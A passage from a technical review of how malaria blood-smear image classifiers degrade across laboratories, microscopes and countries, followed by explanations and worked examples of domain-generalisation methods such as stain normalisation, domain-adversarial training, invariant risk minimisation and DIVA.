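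Hou and colleagues conclude that the network loses only some accuracy in a new laboratory but fails on a new species. The pattern of errors doesn't fit that explanation well. A new species changes the appearance of infected cells, so a network that failed to recognise them would lose sensitivity, but sensitivity was higher on the *P. vivax* cells than on the NIH cells. Nearly all the errors were on uninfected cells, which should look much the same whichever parasite the patient carries. This suggests that the errors came from differences in the stain, the camera or the way the cells were cut out. Comparing BBBC041 with MP-IDB also couldn't isolate the effect of species, because BBBC041 comes from yet another laboratory.

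The AUC fell much less than specificity did, to 0.768, so part of the drop in specificity came from a general rise in scores that pushed healthy cells over the old threshold. A higher threshold would have recovered some specificity but lowered sensitivity.

Cropping complicates the MP-IDB result too. The NIH cells come already cropped, but Hou and colleagues cropped the MP-IDB cells themselves, using expert marks to locate the infected ones and their own software for the uninfected ones. They argue that bad cropping should have hurt specificity most, and specificity stayed higher than sensitivity. But different framing can also make infected cells harder to recognise, so this is only weak evidence that cropping did little harm. Scale also differs between collections, even when the nominal magnification and stain match. *MalariAI* reports that the median marked parasite covers 4.3 times as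 many pixels in BBBC041 as in MP-IDB. The 16-point loss therefore combines laboratory and cropping effects, and it comes from at most 17 patients at one laboratory.

### Why cell results don't give a patient's chance of malaria

Hou and colleagues also use their cell results to calculate a positive predictive value for a population in which 20% of people have malaria. They get 90%, or 52% if the network performs as it did on MP-IDB. These values don't apply to patients, because the calculation combines the share of people who have malaria with sensitivity and specificity measured on individual cells, and a program examines hundreds or thousands of cells from each person.

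With a specificity of 97.4%, a healthy person's smear would produce about 26 false positives per 1,000 cells, so one positive cell isn't enough to diagnose malaria. A threshold for diagnosing a patient would depend on how false positives vary between people, which a test on single cells doesn't measure. For the same reason, the negative predictive value of 99% that Hou and colleagues give for a prevalence of 10% doesn't necessarily apply to whole patients. They do note that a working device would also have to find the cells and combine the results for each slide.

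### One detector at four sites

The 2024 study by Guillon and colleagues comes closer to clinical use because it starts from whole thin-smear images. They trained YOLOv5, a program that draws boxes around objects, on 665 NIH images from 133 patients. One copy found all the red cells and a second found only infected ones. An image counted as positive if the second copy marked at least one cell with a confidence above 0.5.

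They tested this detector on other NIH patients and at three hospitals, including one in an endemic area (Hospital C). Every site photographed its smears with a smartphone at 1000× magnification, but the hospitals' images contained several parasite species, unlike the NIH images. The figures below are averages over five training runs. All rows except the second are for the detector trained only on NIH images.

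| | NIH | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per image | 89.2% | 66.2% | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| The same after adding Hospital A training images | 90.1% | 92.0% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Sensitivity per image | 88.8% | 58.5% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Specificity per image | 90.0% | 84.1% | 86.7% | 49.3% |
| Sensitivity per cell | 79.6% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 52.4% |
| Specificity per cell | 99.77% | 99.65% | 98.92% | 99.26% |

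At Hospital A the detector mostly missed infections. Guillon and colleagues explain that it gave lower confidence scores on unfamiliar images, so many correctly located parasites fell below the cut-off of 0.5. The site-recognition network had also distinguished this hospital's images from the NIH's, but the team didn't repeat that test for the other two hospitals. At Hospital C the detector instead raised false alarms on about half of the negative images. A hospital that lowered its cut-off in response to the failure at A would have had even more false alarms if its own images resembled those from C.

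At Hospital A, sensitivity per cell fell by half, but accuracy per cell fell only from 99.1% to 97.9%, which makes the failure easy to miss. The reported rates imply that about 3% of the cells there were infected, so a program that never reported a parasite would have been about 97% accurate.

Some of the hospital results come from very few images. Hospital C supplied 59 images from 14 patients, and only 15 of the images were negative. Specificity there varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Hospital B reportedly supplied 100 positive and 100 negative images, but with those numbers the reported sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 85.1%, not 83.8%. The published figures match a set of 61 positive and 3 negative images. If that was the set used, the 86.7% specificity at Hospital B is based on only three images and tells us almost nothing.

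### From errors per cell to errors per image

A specificity of 99.26% sounds excellent, yet at Hospital C it came with false alarms in half of the negative images. The reason is that one wrong cell is enough to make a whole image wrong. If each uninfected cell has a probability s of a correct result, and errors occur independently, the probability of at least one false alarm among n cells is

1 − sⁿ

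Guillon and colleagues put the number of red cells in an image at 200 to 400. With 200 cells and s = 0.9926, sⁿ is 0.226, so 77% of negative images should be flagged. With 400 cells, 95% should be. To flag only 5% of negative images with 200 cells, a classifier would need a specificity of 99.97% per cell.

The observed share at Hospital C was about 51%, well below 77%. The same calculation overestimates the false alarms at every site:

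| Negative images flagged | NIH | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, with 200 independent cells | 37% | 50% | 89% | 77% |
| Observed | 10% | 16% | 13% | 51% |

Clustered errors are the likely explanation. A dirty or badly stained smear can produce several false alarms in one image and leave the others clean. At Hospital C, a specificity of 99.26% means an average of about 1.5 false alarms per 200 uninfected cells. If half of the images had none and the other half had three on average, the specificity per cell would be the same, but about 47% of images would be flagged, which is close to the observed share.

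False alarms can also cluster in images that contain real parasites, where they lower specificity per cell but can't turn a negative image positive. Chance may have contributed too, since Hospital C had only 15 negative images. Specificity per cell isn't enough to predict the error rate per image.

Clustering is less desirable when a program counts parasites for a whole patient, because it increases the variation between patients, and Delahunt's detection limit depends on that variation.

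Sensitivity changes in the opposite direction. At Hospital C the detector found only 52% of infected cells but flagged 91% of positive images, because most positive images contain several parasites and finding one is enough. Some of those images were probably flagged only because of false alarms. If false alarms alone flag half of all images, they also flag about half of the positive images in which the detector missed every parasite. Not counting those images as detected lowers the sensitivity per image from 91% to about 82%, assuming that false alarms occur independently of real detections.

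### Adding images from the new hospital

Guillon and colleagues then retrained the detector on the NIH images plus 671 labelled images from 44 patients at Hospital A. Accuracy per image on other Hospital A patients rose from 66.2% to 92.0%, and sensitivity rose from 58.5% to 92.5%. Performance on NIH images stayed about the same.

Adding far fewer images gave much of the benefit. The team tried 5, 20, 50, 100 and 200. Sensitivity improved noticeably with 20 images and had nearly levelled off with 200, with no major difference from using all 671. The team considers 200 images quick to collect at a clinic in an endemic area, but someone also has to mark every infected cell, which is harder than taking the photographs. The number of patients may matter more than the number of images. Hospital A supplied about 15 images per patient, so 200 images could come from as few as 13 people.

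Fine-tuning the trained NIH detector, instead of retraining from scratch, also worked with 200 images. Updating only the last layer improved performance about as reliably as updating the whole network, and the results varied less between runs.

Hospitals B and C contributed no training images, so their results, unlike the gain at Hospital A, show whether the detector got better at handling unfamiliar hospitals. At Hospital B, accuracy per image didn't change, although specificity per cell rose from 98.9% to 99.5%. At Hospital C, accuracy rose by 3.7 points, less than the standard deviation between runs.

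Tran, Visani and colleagues, in *Multi-Domain Information Fusion for Plasmodium Development Stage Recognition*, also found that adding sources doesn't always help. They combined three thin-smear collections, two of *P. vivax* and one of *P. falciparum*, to train a program that locates red cells and names the parasite's stage. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program locates and names objects correctly with few false alarms. Training on all three collections together, rather than on each alone, raised the mAP on BBBC041 from 29.5 to 32.9 but lowered it from 64.9 to 60.1 on the other *P. vivax* collection and from 82.7 to 80.0 on the *P. falciparum* one. Unlike in the Hospital A experiment, the collections differed in species as well as in laboratory, and the program had to distinguish stages that look different in each species.

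When sites are added one at a time, a detector updated with images from the newest site may get worse at the older ones. In a 2025 follow-up, Guillon and colleagues compared four ways to prevent this on thin smears from several sites. The two that mixed stored images from earlier sites into each update helped most. Both require hospitals to let their images be kept and reused, unlike fine-tuning at a single hospital.

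### The same smears under two microscopes

To isolate the effect of optics, Sultani, Nawaz and colleagues photographed the same smear regions under two microscopes, one costing about $3,000 and the other about $160 (*Towards Low-Cost and Efficient Malaria Detection*, 2021). They photographed each of the 1,257 regions, all from patients with *P. vivax*, at 100×, 400× and 1000× on both microscopes, which gave 7,542 images.

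Finding the same cells again took months. A haematologist with more than 20 years of experience marked the parasites and their stages under the expensive microscope at 1000×, while two extra cameras recorded the slide's position. Software then matched visual landmarks to transfer the marks to the other images, and people checked each one. Specialists had been reluctant to use the cheap microscope because its images were so unclear.

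Sultani and colleagues trained four detectors to find infected cells and identify the parasite's stage, using only images from the expensive microscope. The table gives the mAP for Faster R-CNN, the best of the four.

| Training magnification | Test microscope | Test magnification | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000× | Expensive | 1000× | 66.8 |
| 1000× | Expensive | 400× | 31.3 |
| 400× | Expensive | 400× | 61.1 |
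| 400× | Expensive | 1000× | 56.9 |
| 1000× | Cheap | 1000× | 17.1 |
| 400× | Cheap | 400× | 26.7 |
| 1000× | Cheap | 400× | 1.4 |

The detector lost about 50 points when the microscope was changed at 1000×, more than it lost when the magnification was reduced to 400× on the original microscope. When both changed, its score fell almost to zero. The patients, smears, stain and expert labels were the same throughout, so optics alone can cause a very large loss. The images still differed slightly in focus and in how much of each region was visible, because the cheap microscope has a narrower field of view.

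Detectors lost much less accuracy going from 400× to 1000× than from 1000× to 400×. A detector trained at 400× scored 56.9 at 1000×, while one trained at 1000× scored 31.3 at 400×. The score of another detector, YOLO, fell from 62.8 to 36.7 when it was trained at 1000× and tested at 400×, but only from 56.6 to 55.2 the other way round. Sultani and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on sharp images comes to depend on fine detail, and that training on the less detailed 400× images forces it to learn features that work at both magnifications. Even detectors trained at 100× scored only 8.9 to 31.5 at that magnification, probably because the parasites' internal structure is no longer visible.

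Performance on the cheap microscope could be poor because its images look unfamiliar or because they contain too little detail. Training a detector on labelled images from that microscope would separate the two causes, but Sultani and colleagues had set aside no such labels for training. Their adaptation method, which used unlabelled images from the cheap microscope, raised the score at 1000× from 17.1 to 37.5. The test images hadn't changed, so at least 20 of the 50 lost points were due to unfamiliarity. The starting score of 66.8 may be slightly too high, because the team kept matching views of each region in the same part of the data but don't mention keeping all of a patient's regions together.

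Simulated faults also cause large losses. Hou and colleagues added colour casts, noise, blur and low resolution to NIH cell images from unseen slides and tested all eight of their networks. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell by 19 to 34 points. EfficientNet-B0, the most accurate network on clean images, fell from 96.8% to 72.7%, while ResNet-18 fell from 95.9% to 77.1%. These drops varied by 5 to 9 points between seeds, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but high accuracy on clean images didn't guarantee robustness to degraded ones.

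### Thick smears from other countries

The largest reported losses involve thick smears. In *Detection versus Instance Segmentation for Multi-Species Malaria Diagnosis*, Issah, Seidu and Mukamakuza (2026) trained detectors on 2,739 thick-smear images from Rwanda. Their best model had an mAP of 88.8 on Rwandan test images, but performance fell by more than 80% on images from Ghana and Nigeria, which would leave an mAP below 18.

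Issah and colleagues added a high-resolution layer to help the detector find small ring-stage parasites. The layer helped on the Rwandan images but worsened results on the outside collections, probably because it had adapted to fine details of how the Rwandan images were taken. They also tried correcting the new images before analysis, using white blood cells as a reference for stain colour and rescaling the images to match the original pixel size. These corrections improved white cell detection by up to 45% on the Ghanaian images. Detection of *P. falciparum* improved somewhat on the Nigerian images but stayed very low in both countries. Differences in colour and scale therefore explained only part of the poor detection, and a detector that counted white cells correctly could still miss most parasites.

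Igwezeke tested a harder change, from the NIH cells to the mostly thick smears from Uganda. A ResNet-50 trained on the NIH cells had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.974 on other NIH cells, but only 0.578 on 2,432 images from Uganda. A detector trained on whole thin-smear fields from BBBC041 proposed 375 objects in Ugandan images that contained 14,409 marked ones, and only 2 of its boxes overlapped a marked object by at least half. A detector trained on Ugandan images did far better, so the parasites were visible. These losses show that a good result on thin smears is a poor predictor of the result on thick ones, but they don't isolate the effect of the hospital or the phone.

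Small changes in training greatly changed the Ugandan result. Igwezeke compared the original network with four versions that used the same architecture but discouraged overconfident or implausible predictions in different ways. All five scored between 0.969 and 0.977 on the NIH cells, but between 0.578 and 0.757 on the Ugandan images. The version with the lowest NIH score did best in Uganda, so a developer choosing by NIH score would have had no reason to pick it. Each version was trained only once, so the order could change with another seed.

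The networks' confidence scores also gave little indication of their errors. The original network had an average confidence of 94.7% on the Ugandan images, but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.48, which suggests that it was right slightly less than half the time.

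## How do domain-generalisation methods try to cope?

Domain-generalisation methods train on images from several hospitals and look for something that stays the same across them. They have no images from the new hospital, so they must assume that whatever the training hospitals share also holds there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that methods differ in what they assume is shared and in how they estimate it from the training hospitals.

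Ordinary training (ERM) is the baseline, and benchmark results show that it is hard to beat. Let Rₑ(f) be the average loss of classifier f on images from hospital e. With E training hospitals that supply equally many images, ERM minimises

R(f) = (1/E) Σₑ Rₑ(f)

If the numbers are unequal, larger hospitals count for more. A low value of R(f) predicts good performance at a new hospital only if its images resemble the training mixture. Many of the alternatives keep this objective and add a penalty for some kind of difference between hospitals:

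R(f) + λ × penalty

Researchers have to choose the strength λ without images from the new hospital. They can test each value of λ on spare images from the training hospitals, which again assumes that the new hospital resembles them. Or they can leave out each training hospital in turn, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this assumes the training hospitals and the new one come from the same wider population of hospitals.

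### Changing the images

Stain normalisation removes colour differences before the classifier receives an image. In the optical-density model, the densities at a pixel are W c, where W describes the colours of the dyes and c their amounts. The software estimates W for each slide, solves for c and recolours the pixel with the matrix of a reference slide:

I_new = I₀ × 10^(−W_ref c)

In the earlier example, laboratory B recorded a pixel in a nucleus as (95, 38, 88). Its dye amounts were 0.8 and 0.3, so recolouring it with laboratory A's matrix gives (79, 38, 128), the values A would have recorded. The classifier then trains on the recoloured images with the ordinary loss.

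This works if sites differ only in their stains and the software estimates W correctly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *Rethinking Mitosis Detection* that the user must find a suitable reference image and that recolouring can create artefacts and damage information in the image. Versions that also match overall stain strength carry another risk, because a slide can be dark from spending too long in the stain or from being full of tumour nuclei, and a simple correction would lighten the slide in either case.

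Stain augmentation keeps the colour differences between laboratories and adds more by randomly recolouring the training images. Training minimises the average loss ℓ(f(T(x)), y) over labelled images (x, y) and random recolourings T, so a classifier f that relies on one laboratory's colours has a high loss.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Stain-aware Domain Alignment for Imbalance Blood Cell Classification*, take the new colours from other training images. In each batch, their program splits each image's optical densities into a stain matrix and dye amounts. It then sorts the matrices into k clusters by colour, because stains can vary a lot even within one dataset. It recolours each cell with matrices from the other k − 1 clusters and keeps the cell's label. Before each recolouring, it rescales the cell's dye amounts so that their 99th percentiles match those of the image that supplied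 the matrix.

Li and colleagues also penalise the network if recolouring changes its features, the numbers that its internal layers compute from an image. Let u_p(x) be the features at position p in image x, scaled to length 1, and let x* be a recoloured copy. The penalty is

Σ_p ‖u_p(x) − u_p(x*)‖²

averaged over the copies. In the same stage of training, a second loss draws cells of the same type together in feature space and pushes different types apart. Only afterwards does the team train the final classifier.

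Colour augmentation relies on recolouring never changing the correct label and on the random colours covering those of the next hospital. Borrowing colours from the training hospitals creates new combinations of cell and stain, but only with stains those hospitals already had. Randomly changing the dye amounts in an image can produce stains outside that set, but someone has to guess how large the changes should be.

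Neither technique restores detail that a cheaper lens has blurred. They may not remove all traces of the hospital either, since Howard's team could still identify hospitals from normalised slides.

Inter-domain Mixup averages two whole images from different hospitals, along with their labels, and trains the network on the result. The network has to give intermediate scores to intermediate images, which discourages abrupt changes in its predictions between hospitals. However, an image made by blending two cells doesn't show a real cell.

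### Aligning features

Other methods change the features instead of the images. They treat the network as a feature extractor φ followed by a classifier h, so that f(x) = h(φ(x)). If φ(x) has the same distribution at every hospital, h can't use the hospital as a shortcut.

Domain-adversarial training adds a third part, a domain classifier g, which predicts the hospital from the features. With L as the loss of g, the objective is

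min over φ and h, max over g:  R(h∘φ) − λ L(g∘φ)

The domain classifier is trained to recognise the hospital, while the feature extractor is trained to make that difficult and still support the diagnosis. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to do both at once, the gradient reversal layer, which sits between φ and g. When an image passes forward through the network, the layer does nothing. When the error signal passes backward, the layer multiplies it by −λ. A parameter θ in the feature extractor therefore changes by

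θ ← θ − η (∂R/∂θ − λ ∂L/∂θ)

where η is the step size. The first term lowers the diagnostic loss and the second raises the domain classifier's loss. Meanwhile g updates its own parameters in the usual direction. Training aims for what *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes as a saddle point, where neither side can improve by itself. If g performs no better than chance, the features may contain no trace of the hospital, or g may simply be too weak to find it.

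CORAL, short for correlation alignment, needs no second classifier. It compares the covariance matrices of the features, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For d features at hospitals A and B, *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines the penalty as

‖C_A − C_B‖² / (4d²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose there are two features. At A, both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. At B, the variances are 1 and 2 and the covariance is 0.1. The entries of the two matrices differ by 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, so the penalty is 1.32 / 16, or about 0.08. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested also matches the means.

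*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) warns that minimising this penalty alone can produce degenerate features. If φ gives every image the same features, both matrices and the penalty are zero, but diagnosis is impossible. Adding the diagnostic loss prevents that extreme, but a network can still lower the penalty by shrinking all its features and enlarging the weights in h to compensate, which leaves the hospitals as easy to tell apart as before.

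Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences that means and covariances miss. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. With a and a′ drawn from hospital A and b and b′ from hospital B,

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when images from two different hospitals are as similar on average as images from the same hospital. With a suitable kernel, this happens only when the two distributions are identical.

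Researchers first used these penalties for domain adaptation, where they had unlabelled images from the target hospital. In domain generalisation, the penalties align features from the training hospitals with one another, in the hope that a new hospital's features will follow the same distribution. *DIVA* instead trains a network to store information about the site and the class in separate sets of features.

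### When alignment must fail

If hospitals have different shares of positive cases, perfect alignment makes errors unavoidable. Suppose half of the images at hospital A are positive and 5% at hospital B. If the features have the same distribution at both, then any classifier that uses them calls the same share of images positive, q, at both:

1. q_A = q_B = q
2. error_A ≥ |0.50 − q| and error_B ≥ |q − 0.05|
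3. error_A + error_B ≥ 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45

The second line holds because the predicted share exceeds the true share by the false positives minus the false negatives, and the total number of errors can't be smaller than that difference.

If the classifier makes no errors at A, it labels half of B's images positive, though only 5% are. At least 45% of B's images are therefore false positives, and specificity is at most 53%. In the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% and 1.2% of images were positive at the two sites, so the error rates of a network with perfectly aligned features would sum to at least 33%.

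The same example shows why domain-adversarial training can damage a good classifier. Suppose a network diagnoses every image from A and B correctly. If half the images come from each hospital, assigning every positive to A and every negative to B would identify the correct hospital 72.5% of the time. The network would therefore have to lose some diagnostic information to bring the domain classifier's accuracy down to 50%.

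Perfect alignment is rare in practice. If the predicted shares still differ by 10 percentage points, the minimum total error falls from 45% to 35%. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general bound:

error_A + error_B ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y measures how much the class proportions differ between the hospitals, and d_Z measures how much the features differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z.

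The proof uses the fact that a classifier can't make its predictions differ more between hospitals than the features do. It also uses the fact that, at each hospital, the distance between predicted and true class proportions is at most the square root of the error. Together these give d_Y ≤ d_Z + √error_A + √error_B, and rearranging and squaring gives the bound. For shares of 50% and 5% and perfect alignment, the bound is only about 10%, much weaker than the direct argument's. Its advantage is that it works for any degree of alignment. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to any number of classes.

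Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial network on pairs of handwritten and street-number digit datasets with different class proportions. Accuracy on the target dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source dataset kept rising. This pattern fits the theory, although the datasets also differ in appearance. The team saw a similar pattern on datasets it had deliberately unbalanced.

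Alignment can fail even when the class proportions are equal. In another example by Zhao and colleagues, a single measurement is spread evenly from −1 to 0 at hospital A and from 1 to 2 at hospital B. Half of the cases at each hospital are positive: those above −0.5 at A and those below 1.5 at B. A classifier that calls everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive makes no errors. Adding 1 to every value at A and subtracting 1 from every value at B aligns the two sets perfectly, because both then run from 0 to 1. But positive cases now lie above 0.5 at A and below 0.5 at B, so any decision a classifier makes about a value is wrong at exactly one of the hospitals, and its error rates at the two hospitals always sum to 100%.

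Aligning the features of each class separately avoids both problems. Infected cells from A should then resemble infected cells from B, and likewise for healthy cells, but the proportions of infected and healthy cells can differ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include a version of domain-adversarial training that does this. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also reweight the source images to match the target's class proportions. If 50% of source images but only 5% of target images are positive, each positive source image gets a weight of 0.1 and each negative one a weight of 1.9. In domain adaptation, they have to estimate the target's proportions from unlabelled images, but images from training hospitals are labelled, so their proportions are already known.

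Class-by-class alignment still assumes that some features make infected cells look the same everywhere. If one hospital sees mostly *P. vivax* and another *P. falciparum*, forcing their infected cells to look alike may remove the details that identify late-stage parasites. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues more generally that alignment can discard information needed to predict the label, and that the loss may be greater at the target than at the source.

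### Predictors that hold in every hospital

Features can vary between hospitals without doing harm, provided that they mean the same thing everywhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced, therefore looks for features φ for which one final classifier h is the best choice at every hospital:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(h∘φ), where h minimises Rₑ(h∘φ) for every e

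Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction from both inputs is 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ in the first environment and 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both. Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂, which gives smaller errors in these two environments but arbitrarily large ones wherever X₂ stops following Y. IRM is meant to avoid this by using only X₁.

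The objective is hard to solve because it contains a separate minimisation for each hospital. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's score by a number s, fixed at 1, and penalises any hospital where a different s would be better:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (slope of Rₑ(s × f) at s = 1)² ]

If the scores are too extreme at one hospital, shrinking them would reduce the loss there, so the slope of the loss isn't zero and the penalty rises.

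Prevalence shift also causes problems for IRM. Where infected cells are rarer, the same feature implies a lower probability of infection, even if the cells look the same. The best final classifier then differs between hospitals, so IRM penalises a sound feature. IRM therefore needs similar class proportions at all training hospitals or a correction for the difference.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss at the worst training hospital instead of the average:

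minimise maxₑ Rₑ(f)

Robust optimisation gives more weight during training to the hospitals with the highest losses. The resulting guarantee covers the training hospitals and any mixture of them, but not a hospital with a new stain. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, a solution to this robust objective also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the hospitals' losses. In their example, a model trained on any weighted average of the two environments still relies heavily on X₂.

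Large networks can also fit every training image almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero at all hospitals and group DRO has no worst one left to improve. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO needed an unusually strong penalty on large weights, or training had to stop early. With these changes, accuracy for the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Those groups were already in the training data, which makes the problem easier than handling a new hospital.

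Gradient matching compares the directions in which each hospital would change the network. Let Gₑ be the gradient of Rₑ. A small step of size η that reduces the loss at A changes the loss at B by about −η G_A·G_B. If the product is positive, the step helps both hospitals, and if it is negative, the step helps A at B's expense. The objective rewards agreement:

R(f) − γ × (average of G_A·G_B over pairs of hospitals)

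Computing this directly is slow because it requires second derivatives. The Fish algorithm approximates it by copying the network, training the copy briefly on each hospital in turn and then moving the original network's weights part of the way towards the copy's. This relies on the assumption that a change which helps at all the training hospitals will also help at the next one. The method would therefore not exclude a shortcut that works at all the training hospitals, even if it fails at the next one.

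### Meta-learning and flat minima

Meta-learning rehearses the move to a new hospital. At each step, MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) divides the training hospitals into two groups, A and B. It takes a trial step that reduces the loss on A, measures the loss on B afterwards, and updates the original parameters θ to reduce

R_A(θ) + β R_B(θ − α G_A)

where α is the size of the trial step and β the weight given to B. For small steps, the second term is approximately β (R_B − α G_A·G_B), so MLDG also favours gradients that agree. The rehearsal is only useful if the training hospitals differ from one another in the same ways as the next hospital differs from them.

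SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) needs no hospital labels in its training objective. It trains a network normally and averages the parameters from every step between the point where validation loss stops falling and the point where it clearly starts to rise. The average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. If a new hospital shifts the loss surface slightly, a network in a flat region should lose less accuracy than one in a narrow valley. This reasoning applies to moderate shifts, but does not extend to a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses at the new hospital.

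### Why a few hospitals give little information

Even with unlimited images, a small number of hospitals may not show which features are stable. Suppose infected smears at hospital A came from a ward that stained them longer and photographed them with an older phone, so infected cells look darker and blurrier than healthy ones. The pattern is similar at hospital B and reversed at hospital C. The table gives invented values for the average difference between infected and healthy cells.

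| | Darkness | Blur | Darkness + blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Hospital B | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Hospital C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The sum of darkness and blur is stable between A and B, though neither feature is stable alone. If the measurements are equally noisy at both hospitals and the class proportions match, the same rule based on the sum is optimal at each, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. However, this rule misclassifies most cells at C. If C had been among the training hospitals, no combination of the two features would have appeared stable, and IRM could not have used either.

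Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved this in general for a linear model. They assume unlimited data from each hospital, some features whose relation to the label is fixed, and d others whose relation to the label varies by hospital. With more than d training hospitals, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. With d or fewer, it relies on unstable ones, and some predictor based entirely on unstable features has a lower training loss than the best stable one. They expect d to be far larger than the number of hospitals in realistic image data. Stain recipe, acidity, lamp, lens, camera and compression can each affect several features, while the Camelyon17 tissue set covers five hospitals.

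For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can behave almost exactly like the ideal one on the training hospitals and nearly minimise the IRMv1 objective, yet still behave like an ordinarily trained one at a sufficiently different hospital. If the unstable features are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. Similar results hold for several successors of IRM. The theorem proves that such predictors exist but not that training will find one, so IRMv1 isn't guaranteed to work at a new hospital, but it won't necessarily fail there.

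Testing on held-out hospitals is limited by the same shortage. Suppose a method works at all of five randomly chosen hospitals, each left out of training in turn. A method that fails at 45% of hospitals would still pass all five tests about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so this result can't rule out a failure rate that high. More images from the same five hospitals would make each result more precise but wouldn't change that calculation. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence, the method would have to work at all of 59 hospitals.

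## What did the DIVA experiments on malaria cells show?

Ilse and colleagues tested the Domain Invariant Variational Autoencoder (DIVA) on cells from the NIH malaria dataset, treating each patient as a domain. On cells from an unseen patient, DIVA did about as well as ordinary training. Adding unlabelled cells from a similarly stained patient improved its performance, but this result comes from a single test patient.

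### Three encoders and one decoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the program draws each number at random from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. Another set of bell curves, the prior, describes which codes are typical.

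DIVA has three encoders. Each receives the whole image x and produces its own code:

- z_d, for the domain, here the patient
- z_y, for the class, infected or uninfected
- z_x, for any other variation, such as a cell's shape

A single decoder rebuilds the image from all three. *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), a review, classes this approach as variational disentanglement.

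DIVA also uses conditional priors to make z_d store the stain and z_y the parasite, because three encoders alone wouldn't do this. The prior for z_d, p(z_d | d), differs between patients. The prior for z_y, p(z_y | y), differs between classes but is the same for every patient. DIVA learns both of these priors during training, while the prior for z_x is a standard bell curve for all cells. DIVA also has two auxiliary classifiers, one that predicts the patient from z_d and one that predicts the class from z_y.

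DIVA needs only the class encoder and the class classifier to diagnose a new cell, so it doesn't matter that the patient was absent from training and has no prior for z_d.

### The training objective

For a labelled cell, DIVA maximises

E[log p(x | z_d, z_x, z_y)] − β (KL_d + KL_x + KL_y) + α_d E[log q(d | z_d)] + α_y E[log q(y | z_y)]

where E is an average over the random codes.

- The term E[log p(x | z_d, z_x, z_y)] is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately.
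- KL_d, KL_x and KL_y are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far each encoder's bell curves are from the prior for that code.
- The two terms with weights α_d and α_y are high when the auxiliary classifiers give high probabilities to the correct patient and the correct class.

With β = 1, the reconstruction term minus the three divergences is a lower bound on log p(x | d, y), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image given its patient and class.

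Suppose z_y is a single number, and its prior is a bell curve centred on 2 for infected cells and −2 for uninfected ones. The encoder maps a cell to another bell curve, centred on 1. If all the curves have a standard deviation of 1, KL_y is half the squared distance between the encoder's centre and the prior's, which is 0.5 if the cell is infected and 4.5 if it is not.

KL_y also discourages storing the stain in z_y. All infected cells share one prior for z_y, so a z_y that varied with the patient's stain would often be far from that prior. Storing the stain in z_d adds a smaller penalty because the prior for z_d can differ between patients. However, unlike domain-adversarial training, DIVA has no term that measures whether the patient can still be predicted from z_y.

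The weights α_d and α_y usually have to be large, because the reconstruction term adds up errors over thousands of pixel values. *DomainLab* (Sun, Feistner and colleagues, 2024), a software package that includes DIVA, has a demonstration on photographs that uses weights of 100,000 for the domain and 700,000 for the class. With weights this large, the ordinary classification loss may dominate the training of the class encoder, which could explain why DIVA's accuracy is often close to that of an ordinary network.

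### How DIVA learns from unlabelled cells

An unlabelled cell still has an image and a known patient, so only KL_y and the class classifier's term are missing. DIVA replaces them with an average over both possible classes, weighted by the classifier's own probabilities:

E Σ_y q(y | z_y) [β log p(z_y | y) − β log q(z_y | x) + log p(y) − log q(y | z_y)]

Here p(y) is the assumed share of each class. Summing over the classes in this way is called marginalising out the label.

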